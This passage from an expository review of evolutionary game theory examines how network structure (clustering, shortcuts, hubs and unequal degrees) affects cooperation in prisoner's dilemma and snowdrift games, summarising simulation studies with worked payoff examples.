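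### Many cooperators at the start, or few

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, tested whether the number of cooperators rises steadily with the clustering coefficient when degrees stay equal, as it should if clustering simply helped cooperators. They took networks of degree 4, 6 and 8 and swapped pairs of links, keeping every swap that raised the clustering coefficient and a small proportion of the others, until the network had the value they wanted.

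In their game, S = 1 − T, which makes it the donation game in different units and makes payoffs easy to compare. When a cooperator and a defector both have degree k, the cooperator earns more if it has n more cooperating neighbours than the defector and T is below k/(k − n). At degree 8, one extra cooperating neighbour is enough when T is below 8/7, and two are enough when T is below 4/3. Cooperators survived only when T was below 4/3, so the benefit b had to be more than four times the cost c.

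With half the players cooperating at first, the fully ordered networks ended with more cooperators than random graphs of the same degree. But the number did not rise steadily with clustering, because a very small amount of rewiring caused an abrupt drop on the ring. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman attribute the drop to the ring's single dimension, since a block of cooperators can grow only at its two ends and a few rewired links there can stop it. More rewiring gives clusters other directions to expand. Every node kept the same degree, so the result shows that shortcuts can reduce cooperation without any inequality in degree. This supports a similar explanation for the peak of defectors that Kuperman and Abramson had found ten years earlier.

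When only 10 per cent cooperated at first, the comparison between ordered and random networks changed. Cooperators died out completely in some runs, more often on ordered networks than on random ones. In the runs where they survived, their final share depended on clustering much as it did before.

The difference can be explained with a group of three cooperators. On the lattices with six or eight neighbours, some defector always borders two or three members and earns more than any of them, so the group disappears. On a random graph, each nearby defector usually borders only one member. The cooperator in the middle has two cooperating neighbours, so it earns more than these defectors if T is below k/(k − 1), and all its other neighbours copy it. The result is a star of k + 1 cooperators, which can grow further if two of its outer members are linked or if a link connects it to another star.

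On the eight-neighbour lattice, cooperation needs a square of four cooperators to start growing. If a randomly chosen 10 per cent of the players cooperate, a given square consists entirely of cooperators with probability 1 in 10,000. A lattice of 1,000 nodes then contains such a square in fewer than one run in ten. The chance that cooperation grows is even lower, because defectors around the square can earn enough from other cooperators nearby to destroy it.

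Triangles therefore help large clusters of cooperators but can prevent very small ones from getting started. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found the same reversal, at least for T up to about 1.15, when players copy a random, more successful neighbour with a probability that depends on payoffs. Experiments that start with half the population cooperating, as most do, will not show this reversal.

### When copying is noisy

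Under the Fermi rule, shortcuts can help cooperators survive. The ring of degree 4 was the exception to Szabó and colleagues' conjecture that overlapping triangles sustain cooperation at low noise. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2008) studied this exception in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on Newman-Watts networks*. They found that on the plain ring, cooperators die out above T = 1 when the noise K is very low or very high, and do best in between. At T = 1.03, raising K from zero takes the population from all defectors to a mixture, then to all cooperators, and finally back to all defectors.

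They then added shortcuts without removing any links, as in Newman and Watts's variant of the small-world network. They allowed each node at most five neighbours and adjusted payoffs so that a fifth neighbour brought no advantage. All the triangles remained and degrees stayed almost equal, so the simulations isolate the effect of the shortcuts about as well as any in this field.

With the shortcuts in place, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wider range of T. Defectors could survive at some values of T where cooperators had taken over the plain ring, including values below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. When the added links exceeded about 4 per cent of the original number, cooperators could survive above T = 1 even as the noise approached zero. On a plain ring, advancing blocks of cooperators and defectors cannot get around each other, so one strategy eventually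 eliminates the other. Vukov and colleagues found that shortcuts remove this restriction.

The benefit can also appear when shortcuts replace existing links. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) cites a finding by Hauert and Szabó that small-world networks whose nodes all have the same degree sustain cooperation better than square lattices. A square lattice with four neighbours per node has no triangles for rewiring to destroy, which may be why shortcuts do so little harm there.

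*Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property* (Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) used the ordinary Watts-Strogatz model with networks of up to a million nodes. Players updated one at a time by the Fermi rule with β = 1, and the study compared rewiring probabilities of q = 0, 0.1 and 1 at mean degrees of 4 and 16. In the weak game, rewiring widened the range of T in which cooperators and defectors coexist, and at q = 0.1 it promoted cooperation when T was close to 1. Most of the harsher games, with S well below 0, still ended in defection on every network.

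Cooperators did worse with 16 neighbours than with 4, even though the larger neighbourhood raises the ring's clustering coefficient from 0.5 to 0.7. Pereira and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods brought the results closer to those of a population with constantly changing partners. They added up payoffs and kept β the same, so a player with 16 neighbours also faces larger payoff differences and copies less randomly than one with 4, and this lower effective noise may explain some of the change. Their rewired networks also have unequal degrees, so the benefit at q = 0.1 cannot be attributed to the shortcuts alone.

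*Public goods games on any population structure* (2026) considers a related game in which group members pay into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared. On Watts-Strogatz networks of 100 nodes, cooperation needed a smaller multiplier when clustering was higher. This agrees with Masuda and Aihara's result for the middle range of T, but not with Pereira and colleagues' result for T close to 1.

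The effect of small-world structure on cooperation varies across these simulations. Shortcuts give defectors new cooperators to exploit, but they also give isolated cooperators new support. Rewiring also removes triangles that large clusters depend on. Under copy-the-best and at intermediate T, rewiring usually reduces cooperation if many players cooperate at the start. At degree 4, with noisy copying and T only slightly above 1, it can increase cooperation. A claim that small worlds help or harm cooperation should therefore specify at least T, the mean degree and the copying rule.

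### Adding influential players and hubs

Researchers have also added well-connected players to small-world networks, in two different ways. In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (2002), Kim, Trusina and colleagues added one-way links from about 200 players to a single influential player, whom they could copy but did not influence. The underlying network was a 32 by 32 lattice with eight neighbours per node and up to one added shortcut for every ten nodes. Players copied whichever neighbour had the highest average payoff per game, and occasionally switched to a random strategy.

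At T = 1.3, cooperation stayed close to 76 per cent without the influential node. With it, cooperation occasionally collapsed suddenly and then recovered more slowly. A collapse began when the influential node defected while seven of its eight neighbours cooperated. Its average payoff was 7 × 1.3/8, or about 1.14, while no cooperator can average more than 1. Every node in the audience therefore defected in the next round, and defection spread from there. With six cooperating neighbours, the influential node would have averaged 0.975, less than the 1 averaged by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

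Shortcuts made the breakdowns more frequent. The longer of the two typical waiting times between them fell from about 1,945 rounds without shortcuts to about 993 with one shortcut for every ten nodes. More shortcuts sped up recovery at T = 1.45, where about 60 per cent normally cooperated, but slowed it at T = 1.3. Kim and colleagues attribute the slowdown to new links more often joining a defector to a cooperator when most of the population cooperates.

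The influential node in this model is a poor guide to how hubs behave in general, because it plays only with its ordinary neighbours. The other players it influences can all become defectors without reducing its payoff. Breakdowns in cooperation were also rarer and milder when players updated at random times instead of simultaneously.

In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* (2007), Fu, Liu and Wang took a ring of 2,001 nodes with four neighbours each, chose some nodes as hubs, and added 1,000 shortcuts that each had at least one end at a hub. The hubs played with all their neighbours. The mean degree stayed at about 5, so changing the number of hubs changed only how unequally the links were distributed. With a single hub, half the population was linked to it. With 41 hubs, each hub had about 29 neighbours. If every node was a hub, the shortcuts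 were placed at random.

Under proportional imitation, cooperation peaked when a small fraction of the nodes were hubs, and was lower at both extremes. A single hub is risky because a defector that takes it over can spread defection to the whole network, which then rarely recovers. Fu and colleagues argue that when there are several hubs, the cooperating ones can help return a defecting hub to cooperation. The random shortcuts, by contrast, left cooperators almost extinct at high T. A later paper, *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (2017), examines the range between equal and extremely unequal degrees more generally and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

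The starting share of cooperators hardly mattered in this model. With 41 hubs, populations that began with 20, 50 or 80 per cent cooperators ended with almost the same share. The effect of hubs depended on how payoffs were counted. When Fu and colleagues replaced each player's total payoff with the average per neighbour, the number of hubs made almost no difference to cooperation at T = 1.1 or T = 1.3. The hubs had helped cooperation only because players with more neighbours could earn more in total.

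## How much cooperation scale-free networks sustained

Hubs form in Barabási-Albert networks as the networks grow, unlike the hubs that Fu and colleagues placed on a ring by hand. In 2005, Santos and Pacheco published simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma on Barabási-Albert networks in *Physical Review Letters*. Cooperators did so well that the paper's title called scale-free networks a "unifying framework" for the emergence of cooperation. Later researchers confirmed the basic result but questioned how general it is.

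### Cooperators in the majority from T = 1 to T = 2

Santos and Pacheco used networks of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4. Half the nodes, chosen at random, started as cooperators, and every node updated its strategy by proportional imitation, based on total payoffs. Santos and Pacheco let the population settle for 10,000 generations, measured the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and averaged the results of 100 runs for each value of T.

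On Barabási-Albert networks, cooperators stayed in the majority for every T from 1 to 2, and their share fell below 80 per cent only when T was large. On the baseline rings, with the same game and copying rule, cooperators survived only for T slightly above 1. When T is close to 2, a defector earns almost twice as much as a cooperator from each cooperating neighbour, so cooperators can out-earn defectors only by having many more cooperating neighbours, as some nodes on a scale-free network do.

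The result also held when Santos and Pacheco grew the network using a model by Dorogovtsev and colleagues, in which each new node attaches to both ends of an existing link. Szabó and Fáth reproduce the curves for both models in their review and note that cooperation was especially high on the Dorogovtsev network.

An average over 100 runs can hide large swings within each run. Li and Yong (2015), in *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks*, plotted individual runs of the weak game at T = 1.5 on preferential-attachment networks of 10,000 nodes. They report that the share of cooperators fluctuated widely, sometimes rose only after a very large number of generations, and sometimes collapsed from a high level. In their view, cooperation on these networks emerges "only statistically, or by chance". They plotted too few runs to show how often such swings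 happen.

Li and Yong also found less cooperation on average than Santos and Pacheco did. In their averages over 100 networks, defectors became more common from T = 1.4 upwards and came to dominate. A difference in mean degree may explain this. Li and Yong describe a growth model in which each new node makes d links, so their value of d = 4 would give a mean degree of 8, twice Santos and Pacheco's. But elsewhere they call the same number an average, so the mean degree is uncertain.

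### Population size, mean degree and limits on hubs

Santos and Pacheco tested the result further with Rodrigues in a 2006 paper in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. They varied the population size, and cooperators dominated in communities of about 100 as well as in large ones. The smallest populations are a demanding test because their hubs have fewer neighbours. The oldest nodes in a Barabási-Albert network of 100 nodes have only about 20 neighbours, according to the square-root rule for the growth of degrees.

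Larger networks may still be better for cooperators. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, another simulation study, found that adding nodes while keeping the mean degree constant benefits cooperation. It attributes this to the higher maximum degree of larger networks, which gives them a wider range of degrees. This is compatible with the 2006 result, since cooperators can be in the majority in a small network and have a larger majority in a big one.

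Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco also capped the number of neighbours a node could have, and cooperators still dominated. People and animals can maintain only so many relationships, so a result that needed hubs with hundreds of neighbours would apply to few real populations. In a Barabási-Albert network of 10,000 nodes with mean degree 4, about 130 nodes would normally have more than 20 neighbours, so even a cap of 20 would leave many nodes with several times the average number.

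Mean degree mattered much more. As Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco increased it, cooperation first rose and then collapsed to the well-mixed result. This collapse must happen eventually, because adding enough links connects every node to every other, leaving them all with the same degree and no hubs. Li and Yong put the favourable range at values of d below about 10.

The initial rise may depend on starting with many cooperators. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) examines populations in which cooperators are rare at first, where cooperation under total payoffs decreased as the mean degree increased. Santos and Pacheco, writing with Lenaerts in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, describe the benefit as occurring on sparse graphs under strong selection, where payoffs fully determine fitness.

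### Varying both payoffs

The weak game fixes S at 0, so a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2. When T is above 1, the game is a strict prisoner's dilemma if S is below 0 and a snowdrift game if S is between 0 and 1.

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate, and cooperators can survive even in a well-mixed population.

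Each population had 10,000 members, and the networks had a mean degree of 4. The copying rule and the numbers of generations and runs were the same as in the 2005 experiments. Santos and colleagues split the 100 runs evenly among ten networks of each type, so that one unusual network could not determine the result.

| Population | Strict prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators die out | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
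| Random network with mildly unequal degrees | Cooperators survive in part of the range | Defectors prevail only at higher T |
| Randomly wired network with scale-free degrees | Cooperators survive in a wider range | Cooperators dominate at every T |
| Barabási-Albert network | Cooperators survive at still more negative S | Defectors die out |

Cooperation increased as degrees became more unequal, and the Barabási-Albert networks sustained more of it than randomly wired networks with the same degrees. The results held for populations from about 100 to 100,000, although chance made individual outcomes less clear-cut in the smallest ones. Updating nodes one at a time made no qualitative difference.

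Devlin and Treloar (2009), in *Evolution of Cooperation through the Heterogeneity of Random Networks*, measured inequality by a standardised variance of the degree distribution and found that it accurately predicted how well cooperators did on random networks. The effect of inequality therefore seems to be gradual, and hubs can help cooperators even in networks without a power-law degree distribution.

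Santos and colleagues explain the overall pattern by two opposing effects. Long-range links keep cooperators from forming compact clusters, which makes it easier for defectors to invade when S is negative. Unequal degrees help cooperators because individuals play different numbers of games, and this effect was stronger on these networks.

They illustrate the second effect with a cooperator that has N₁ neighbours and a defector that has N₂. If each has N_D defecting neighbours, their total payoffs are:

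cooperator: N₁ − N_D + S × N_D

defector: (N₂ − N_D) × T

Suppose T = 1.5, S = 0, and each player has four neighbours, two of them defectors. A cooperator then earns 2 and a defector earns 3. When both have the same number and mixture of neighbours, the defector earns more as long as at least one neighbour cooperates. But a cooperator with 20 neighbours, two of them defectors, earns 18, while the defector with four neighbours still earns 3.

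By the same formulas, a defecting hub with 20 neighbours, two of them defectors, earns 27, while a cooperator with four neighbours earns 2. Unequal degrees thus give an advantage to whoever occupies the hubs. Cooperators gain overall because when neighbours copy a hub, its payoff rises if it cooperates and falls if it defects.

### Why a negative S hurts more than a high T

Santos and colleagues found that on randomly wired scale-free networks, a high T did little harm to cooperation, but a negative S remained a serious obstacle. The value of S at which cooperators died out changed little as T increased.

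Part of the reason is visible even without a network. In a well-mixed population with a fraction x of cooperators, a defector's average lead over a cooperator, per game, is

(T − 1) × x − S × (1 − x).

The first term is the extra gain from exploiting cooperators. The second, which is positive when S is negative, is the loss a defector avoids when it meets another defector. A high T therefore matters most when cooperators are common, and a negative S matters most when they are rare.

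At the two extremes of the range, the defector's lead is x when T = 2 and S = 0, and 1 − x when T = 1 and S = −1, where x is the fraction of the population that cooperates. The leads are equal when half the population cooperates, but when only 10 per cent cooperate they are 0.1 and 0.9. In the weak game, where S = 0, the defector's lead shrinks towards zero as cooperators become scarce, whereas a negative S maintains a lead until no cooperators remain.

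This matters on networks because cooperation often drops sharply at the start of a run. The cooperators that remain then have many defecting neighbours, and each one lowers their payoff when S is negative. Santos and colleagues note that earlier work had found S to be the stronger deterrent in infinite populations without a network.

A negative S also weakens the particular advantage that hubs give to cooperators. Consider a cooperating hub with 200 neighbours:

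| Share of neighbours cooperating | Earnings at S = 0 | At S = −0.5 | At S = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| One quarter | 50 | −25 | −100 |

At S = 0, additional neighbours never lower a cooperator's earnings. The hub earns 50 even when three quarters of its neighbours defect, while a defector with four neighbours earns at most 8 at T = 2. At S = −0.5, the same hub earns −25, so its many neighbours leave it worse off than a defector surrounded by defectors, which earns 0. Raising T cannot have this effect, because a cooperator's payoff does not depend on T.

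### The weak game is a border case

The choice of S = 0 in the original experiments matters if hubs help cooperators much less when S is negative, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez point out in their 2009 review. The weak game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, so results for it may apply more to snowdrift games than to prisoner's dilemmas in general.

The snowdrift game borders the prisoner's dilemma at S = 0, and in a well-mixed population cooperation falls smoothly to zero as S approaches that border. The stable fraction of cooperators in the snowdrift game is S/(S + T − 1). At T = 1.5, this fraction is one half when S = 0.5, one sixth when S = 0.1 and zero when S = 0. A network that greatly increases cooperation in snowdrift games with small S could therefore also do so at S = 0, without helping much in stricter dilemmas, where S is negative.

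Roca and colleagues compared three kinds of random network, each with a mean degree of 8. In the first, every node had exactly eight neighbours. The second had an Erdős-Rényi degree distribution, and the third was a Barabási-Albert network. Players updated their strategies by proportional imitation based on total payoffs, and half of them cooperated at the start.

Cooperation clearly increased with the inequality of degrees in the snowdrift games. The effect was weaker in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where S is negative. Roca and colleagues found similar results on another type of scale-free network. They argue that hubs favour cooperators when having more neighbours raises a cooperator's payoff whatever those neighbours do, which requires S to be positive.

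Santos and his co-authors, however, said that making S slightly negative did not change their results for the weak game. This is consistent with the findings of Roca and colleagues, who looked at the whole range of S from −1 to 0. Suppose a network produced full cooperation for every T between 1 and 2 when S was above −0.2, and none when S was lower. Reducing S slightly from zero would then make no difference, but average cooperation over all these strict dilemmas would be only 20 per cent.

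The two groups also used different mean degrees, 4 for Santos and colleagues and 8 for Roca and colleagues. The benefit of scale-free networks depends on mean degree, so their results may differ in detail. But both found that cooperators do best when S is positive, and that hubs protect cooperators in only part of the strict prisoner's dilemma.

### How far the benefit extends into strict dilemmas

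A replication by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, shows more exactly where the benefit ends. They used preferential-attachment networks of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of about 4, total payoffs, and Santos and Pacheco's copying rule. With T = 1.1875 and S = −0.1875, nearly the whole population cooperated after a few thousand generations. On Watts-Strogatz networks with the same mean degree, defection prevailed at every rewiring probability they tried, from 0 to 1.

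With T = 1.375 and S = −0.375, however, the scale-free population consistently reached full defection within a few hundred generations. Both games are donation games in different units, with a benefit b about 6.3 times the cost c in the first and about 3.7 times in the second. Cooperation on these networks therefore seems to collapse between those ratios. In the weak game, Santos and Pacheco's cooperators were still in the majority at T = 1.375 and well beyond it.

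Even the cooperation at T = 1.1875 was fragile. When nodes picked a strategy at random 1 per cent of the time instead of following the copying rule, the level of cooperation fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 50 per cent. Cooperation also depended on the initial share of cooperators. With 10 per cent cooperators at the start, most runs ended with none, and with 20 per cent, cooperation stayed very low. Izquierdo and colleagues illustrate each of these cases with a single representative run, so the percentages are approximate.

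The starting share of cooperators hardly mattered on Fu and colleagues' ring with added hubs, but they used the weak game, in which S is zero. When S is negative, a low starting share is much more dangerous for cooperation, because the first cooperators lose payoff against nearly all their neighbours before they can spread.

Li and Yong go further and conclude that hubs promote cooperation only in the weak game. This conclusion is too strong because the strict game in their experiments had T = 1.8 and S = −0.8, so b was only 2.25 times c. The failure of cooperation in such a harsh game is compatible with the success that Izquierdo and colleagues found in a milder one.

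Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, found slightly less cooperation on scale-free networks than on networks whose nodes all have the same degree. They simulated the donation game on networks of 10,000 nodes and averaged the long-run share of cooperators over all cost-to-benefit ratios between 0 and 1. Random regular graphs had the highest average and Barabási-Albert networks the lowest. On all the networks, cooperation gave way to defection when the benefit-to-cost ratio fell to roughly the mean degree minus one, or about 3 at a mean degree of 4.

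But in their model, a node's payoff came from one game with a randomly chosen neighbour, not from the sum of its games with all its neighbours, so a hub with 200 neighbours could earn no more than a node with two. Their result is evidence that unequal degrees alone do not help cooperators in the donation game, but it does not show what happens on networks where hubs can earn more.

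## Why cooperators hold the hubs, and what happens on random graphs

Hubs usually earn more than their neighbours, so their neighbours tend to copy them. In the weak game, a hub that defects earns T times as much as it would by cooperating with the same neighbours, but it loses this advantage as they copy it, because defectors earn nothing from each other. A hub that cooperates earns 1 from each neighbour that copies it. This feedback works only if nodes add up their payoffs, because otherwise a hub's many links would not make it a high earner.

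### Two linked hubs

Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are neighbours, and each has 20 other neighbours with no further links. Half of these cooperate at first, and T is 1.8. Under proportional imitation, as long as neither hub changes its strategy, the two hubs earn:

| | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 19.8 |
| After one generation, on average | 12.2 | 10.4 |
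| Once all the neighbours have copied their hubs | 20 | 1.8 |

The defecting hub starts with almost twice the cooperating hub's earnings, but those earnings lead its neighbours to copy it. In the first generation, each of its ten cooperating neighbours becomes a defector with probability 0.52, while each defecting neighbour of the cooperating hub becomes a cooperator with probability 0.22. After one generation, the cooperating hub earns slightly more on average.

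The cooperating hub could still copy the defecting hub before this happens, but the probability is only about 1.2 per cent in the first generation, because it draws the defecting hub in one of 21 comparisons and then copies it with probability 0.26. Once all the neighbours have copied their hubs, the cooperating hub earns more than any node around it and cannot change. The defecting hub then has a 2.3 per cent chance of becoming a cooperator in each generation, so the change takes about 44 generations on average.

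In this isolated example, cooperation may spread no further. The converted hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while each of its 20 defecting neighbours earns 1.8, so none of them will copy it, and it may return to defection by copying one of them. A single cooperator among the 20 would raise the hub's earnings to 2, and the defectors would then begin to copy it. On a scale-free network, most of a hub's neighbours have other links, through which they can copy cooperators elsewhere.

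Szabó and Fáth simulate a larger version that allows for such outside influence. Each hub has 49 other neighbours, T is 1.5, and nodes copy by the Fermi rule. The hubs' neighbours also adopt each other's strategies at random with probability 0.1, as a stand-in for the rest of the network. The defecting hub again starts ahead, earning about 38 against the cooperating hub's 24 or 25. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperators spread around the cooperating hub and become rarer around the defecting one, until the cooperating hub earns the most and the others follow it. The same happens when the hubs have slightly different numbers of neighbours.

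If the random copying were too strong, however, both hubs would have the same mixture of neighbours regardless of their own strategies, and the defecting hub would continue to earn the higher payoff.

The outcome can be calculated exactly on a star, a network with a single hub whose neighbours have no other links. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, show that everyone ends up defecting if the hub defects. If the hub cooperates, it needs enough cooperating neighbours to earn more than T, the payoff of each defecting neighbour. Once it does, the number of cooperators can only grow, until everyone cooperates.

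In the weak game, two cooperating neighbours are enough for any T between 1 and 2, even if the hub has 200 neighbours. At T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the same hub needs 68, because every defecting neighbour lowers its payoff by 0.5. The feedback is therefore much harder to start when S is negative, which fits the earlier finding that hubs protect cooperators in only part of the strict prisoner's dilemma.

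### Defecting hubs that never change

The defecting hub in the first example can change because it is directly linked to a hub that earns more. Floría and colleagues also analyse two hubs without such a link. The cooperating hub is linked to all the defecting hub's neighbours and to some additional nodes, all cooperators.

Here the defecting hub never changes strategy. A cooperator among the shared neighbours earns 1 from the cooperating hub and 1 from each cooperator it is linked to among the other shared neighbours. The defecting hub plays against this cooperator and all of those cooperators too, so it faces at least as many cooperators and earns T from each instead of 1.

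The cooperating hub is equally secure if it has enough neighbours of its own. In the weak game, two such neighbours are enough when the shared neighbours have no links among themselves. The shared neighbours then switch between cooperation and defection forever, because each can copy either hub. If there are many shared neighbours and the cooperating hub has relatively few others, the average share of cooperators among the shared neighbours is close to 1/(T + 1), or 36 per cent at T = 1.8.

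So the feedback does not guarantee that cooperators will take every hub. Floría and colleagues note that simulations of scale-free networks often produce similar arrangements, with two rival hubs and a changeable population between them.

Exact results of this kind are rare. Unless selection is weak, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network and is feasible only for special structures such as stars (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*). The evidence about hubs in whole scale-free networks with strong selection therefore still comes from simulations.

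### Permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switchers

Most simulations report only the total share of cooperators. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues recorded what each node did. They ran the weak game with proportional imitation and total payoffs on Erdős-Rényi graphs and Barabási-Albert networks, both with 4,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. They let each population settle for at least 5,000 generations, followed it for another 10,000, and averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs.

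Some nodes cooperated throughout the 10,000 generations, some defected throughout, and the rest switched between the two. Over a wide range of T, the switchers were the largest group, so the share of cooperators can stay steady while many individual nodes change strategy. Permanent cooperators and permanent defectors were never neighbours, because the one that earned less would eventually have copied the other, so there were always switchers between them.

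The two types of network differed in how these classes were arranged:

| | Erdős-Rényi graphs | Barabási-Albert networks |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cooperators | Several separate groups, except at low T | Always a single group, which includes the hubs |
| Their number as T rises | Falls abruptly | Falls gradually |
| Switchers | Almost the whole population at some values of T | Well below the whole population |
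| Permanent defectors | Several groups, which merge into one before T reaches 2 | Several groups, until defectors occupy the entire network |

When T was only slightly above 1, the random graphs had more permanent cooperators than the scale-free networks, and for a small range of T nearly all the cooperation on the random graphs was permanent. At moderate T, the scale-free networks had more permanent cooperators.

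Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues attribute the abrupt fall in cooperation on random graphs to permanent cooperators' contact with switchers, who spend more of their time defecting as T rises. When permanent cooperators split into several small groups, a large share of them border switchers. In a single large group, many members have only permanent cooperators as neighbours. They keep earning from each other whatever happens outside the group, and they support the members at its edge. As T increases, the group on a scale-free network loses its outer members first and its hubs last.

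### When a group of cooperators holds

In the weak game, a member of a group of cooperators earns k_c if it has k_c cooperating neighbours, and a defector next to it earns T for each of its own cooperating neighbours. The member never copies this defector if the defector has at most k_c/T cooperating neighbours. The group is permanent if this is true for every member and every defector next to that member.

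At T = 1.6, a member with k_c = 4 earns 4, and a defector earns more only if it has more than k_c/T = 2.5 cooperating neighbours. The member won't copy a defector with two, which earns 3.2, but may copy one with three, which earns 4.8.

At the same T, a hub with 30 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector with 18 or fewer cooperating neighbours. About 98 per cent of the nodes in a Barabási-Albert network of mean degree 4 have at most 18 neighbours in total, so hardly any node could earn enough by defecting to threaten this hub. The hub's ordinary neighbours are less secure, since their safety depends on their own cooperating neighbours, but they can always copy the hub again after a spell of defection.

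A member with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1, and any defector beside it earns at least T. Each member that borders a defector therefore needs at least two cooperating neighbours, and the simplest arrangement that gives everyone two is a closed loop. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, which extends these simulations, found that the last permanent cooperators on Erdős-Rényi graphs form loops at high T. Each member earns 2 from its neighbours in the loop and is safe as long as no defector beside it ever has a second cooperating neighbour. Few loops on a random graph meet this condition, because it must hold even when nearby switchers happen to cooperate.

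The probability that an Erdős-Rényi graph contained any group of permanent cooperators started to fall at an intermediate T and dropped suddenly to zero at T = 2. Loops can also explain this sudden drop. At that point, a defector with one cooperating neighbour begins to earn more than a loop member, which earns 2, so every exposed loop becomes vulnerable at once. To survive a higher T, a group needs members with three or more cooperating neighbours. Small groups of this kind contain overlapping loops, which are very rare on random graphs.

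On Barabási-Albert networks, this probability stayed at 1 until T was above 2, then fell gradually to zero. These networks contain many more short loops than random graphs. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues use estimates that put the number of loops of length L on the order of (log N)^L for a Barabási-Albert network and (mean degree − 1)^L for a random graph. For N = 4,000 and a mean degree of 4, these are 8.3^L and 3^L. The hubs also join loops that would otherwise be separate, which may be why the permanent cooperators always form one group.

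### Which degrees the permanent cooperators have

On Barabási-Albert networks, the role of the hubs changes at a T of about 1.7. According to *Robustness of Cooperation*, permanent cooperators have all kinds of degrees below this value, while switchers are spread fairly evenly over nodes of low and intermediate degree. At higher T, every node above a certain degree is a permanent cooperator, and practically no node below that degree is one. The surviving defectors and the switchers are therefore confined to the less connected nodes. Permanent defectors were not concentrated at well-connected nodes, where they lose earnings as their neighbours copy them.

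Hubs are not always the best refuge for cooperators. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied scale-free networks with a high clustering coefficient. Such networks behave as if their nodes had positions in a hidden space, with nearby nodes more likely to be linked. Cooperators formed clusters in this space, which shielded them from defectors much as clusters do on a lattice. Under some conditions, these clusters sustained cooperation better than the most connected nodes did, and unequal degrees could reduce cooperation.

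### Hubs in a randomly wired network

Unequal degrees alone do not produce the single group of permanent cooperators. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) randomly rewired Barabási-Albert networks with 4,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, keeping every node's degree unchanged. Among other effects, this breaks many links between hubs. They used the same game and copying rule as the 2007 study.

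As in the earlier experiments by Santos and colleagues, there was less cooperation than on the original Barabási-Albert networks, but it survived up to a higher T than on Erdős-Rényi graphs. The permanent cooperators could now form more than one group. More surprisingly, there were fewer of them than on either of the other two types of network. For T between 1.2 and 1.9, most of the population were switchers, and they provided most of the cooperation. High-degree nodes were still more likely to cooperate than others.

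So hubs favour cooperators even when the wiring is random, but they do much less to make cooperation permanent. This can happen, for example, when rival hubs are not linked to each other, a case Floría and colleagues analysed, because the neighbours they share keep switching between cooperation and defection.

Poncela and colleagues also tried to replace the simulations with equations for the share of cooperators at each degree. In these equations, every node has the same share of cooperators among its neighbours, so a defector always earns T times as much as a cooperator of the same degree. At T = 1.5, a defector with four neighbours would copy only cooperators with more than six, whereas a cooperator with four would copy any defector with three or more.

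When a random half of the nodes started as cooperators, the equations predicted that cooperation would die out for every T above 1, whether the degrees followed a power law or a Poisson distribution. The simulations contradict this, because the equations give a cooperating hub and a defecting hub the same mixture of neighbours and so leave out the feedback around hubs. The equations did predict survival when all the cooperators started on the highest-degree nodes, and simulations with that arrangement roughly agreed. Starting on the hubs can therefore help cooperators, but their success from a random start depends on local differences that averages by degree do not capture.

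### Mildly unequal degrees

Erdős-Rényi graphs have no real hubs, but their nodes differ in degree. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* (2005), Durán and Mulet compared these graphs with random graphs whose nodes all have the same degree. They used the weak game with the copy-the-best rule, so the outcome depended only on the network, the starting arrangement and T.

In simulations where every node had the same degree, the final share of cooperators changed only in jumps, at T = 4/3 and 3/2 for degree 4 and at T = 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3 for degree 5. Raising T matters only when it changes whether a cooperator with s₁ cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with s₀, which happens at T = s₁/s₀. The values above are the only such fractions between 1 and 2.

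For a degree k of 5 or more, Durán and Mulet distinguish three ranges:

- Below T = k/(k − 1), a cooperator out-earns any defector that has fewer cooperating neighbours. Clusters of cooperators grow until they meet defectors with too many cooperating neighbours to be converted.
- Between k/(k − 1) and 3/2, neither strategy has a consistent advantage at the edges of clusters, and the share of cooperators can keep fluctuating.
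- Above 3/2, a defector with one cooperating neighbour fewer than a cooperator usually still earns more. Cooperators rarely spread and end up in the minority.

At degree 4, the middle range was missing, and the cooperators were already at a disadvantage above 4/3.

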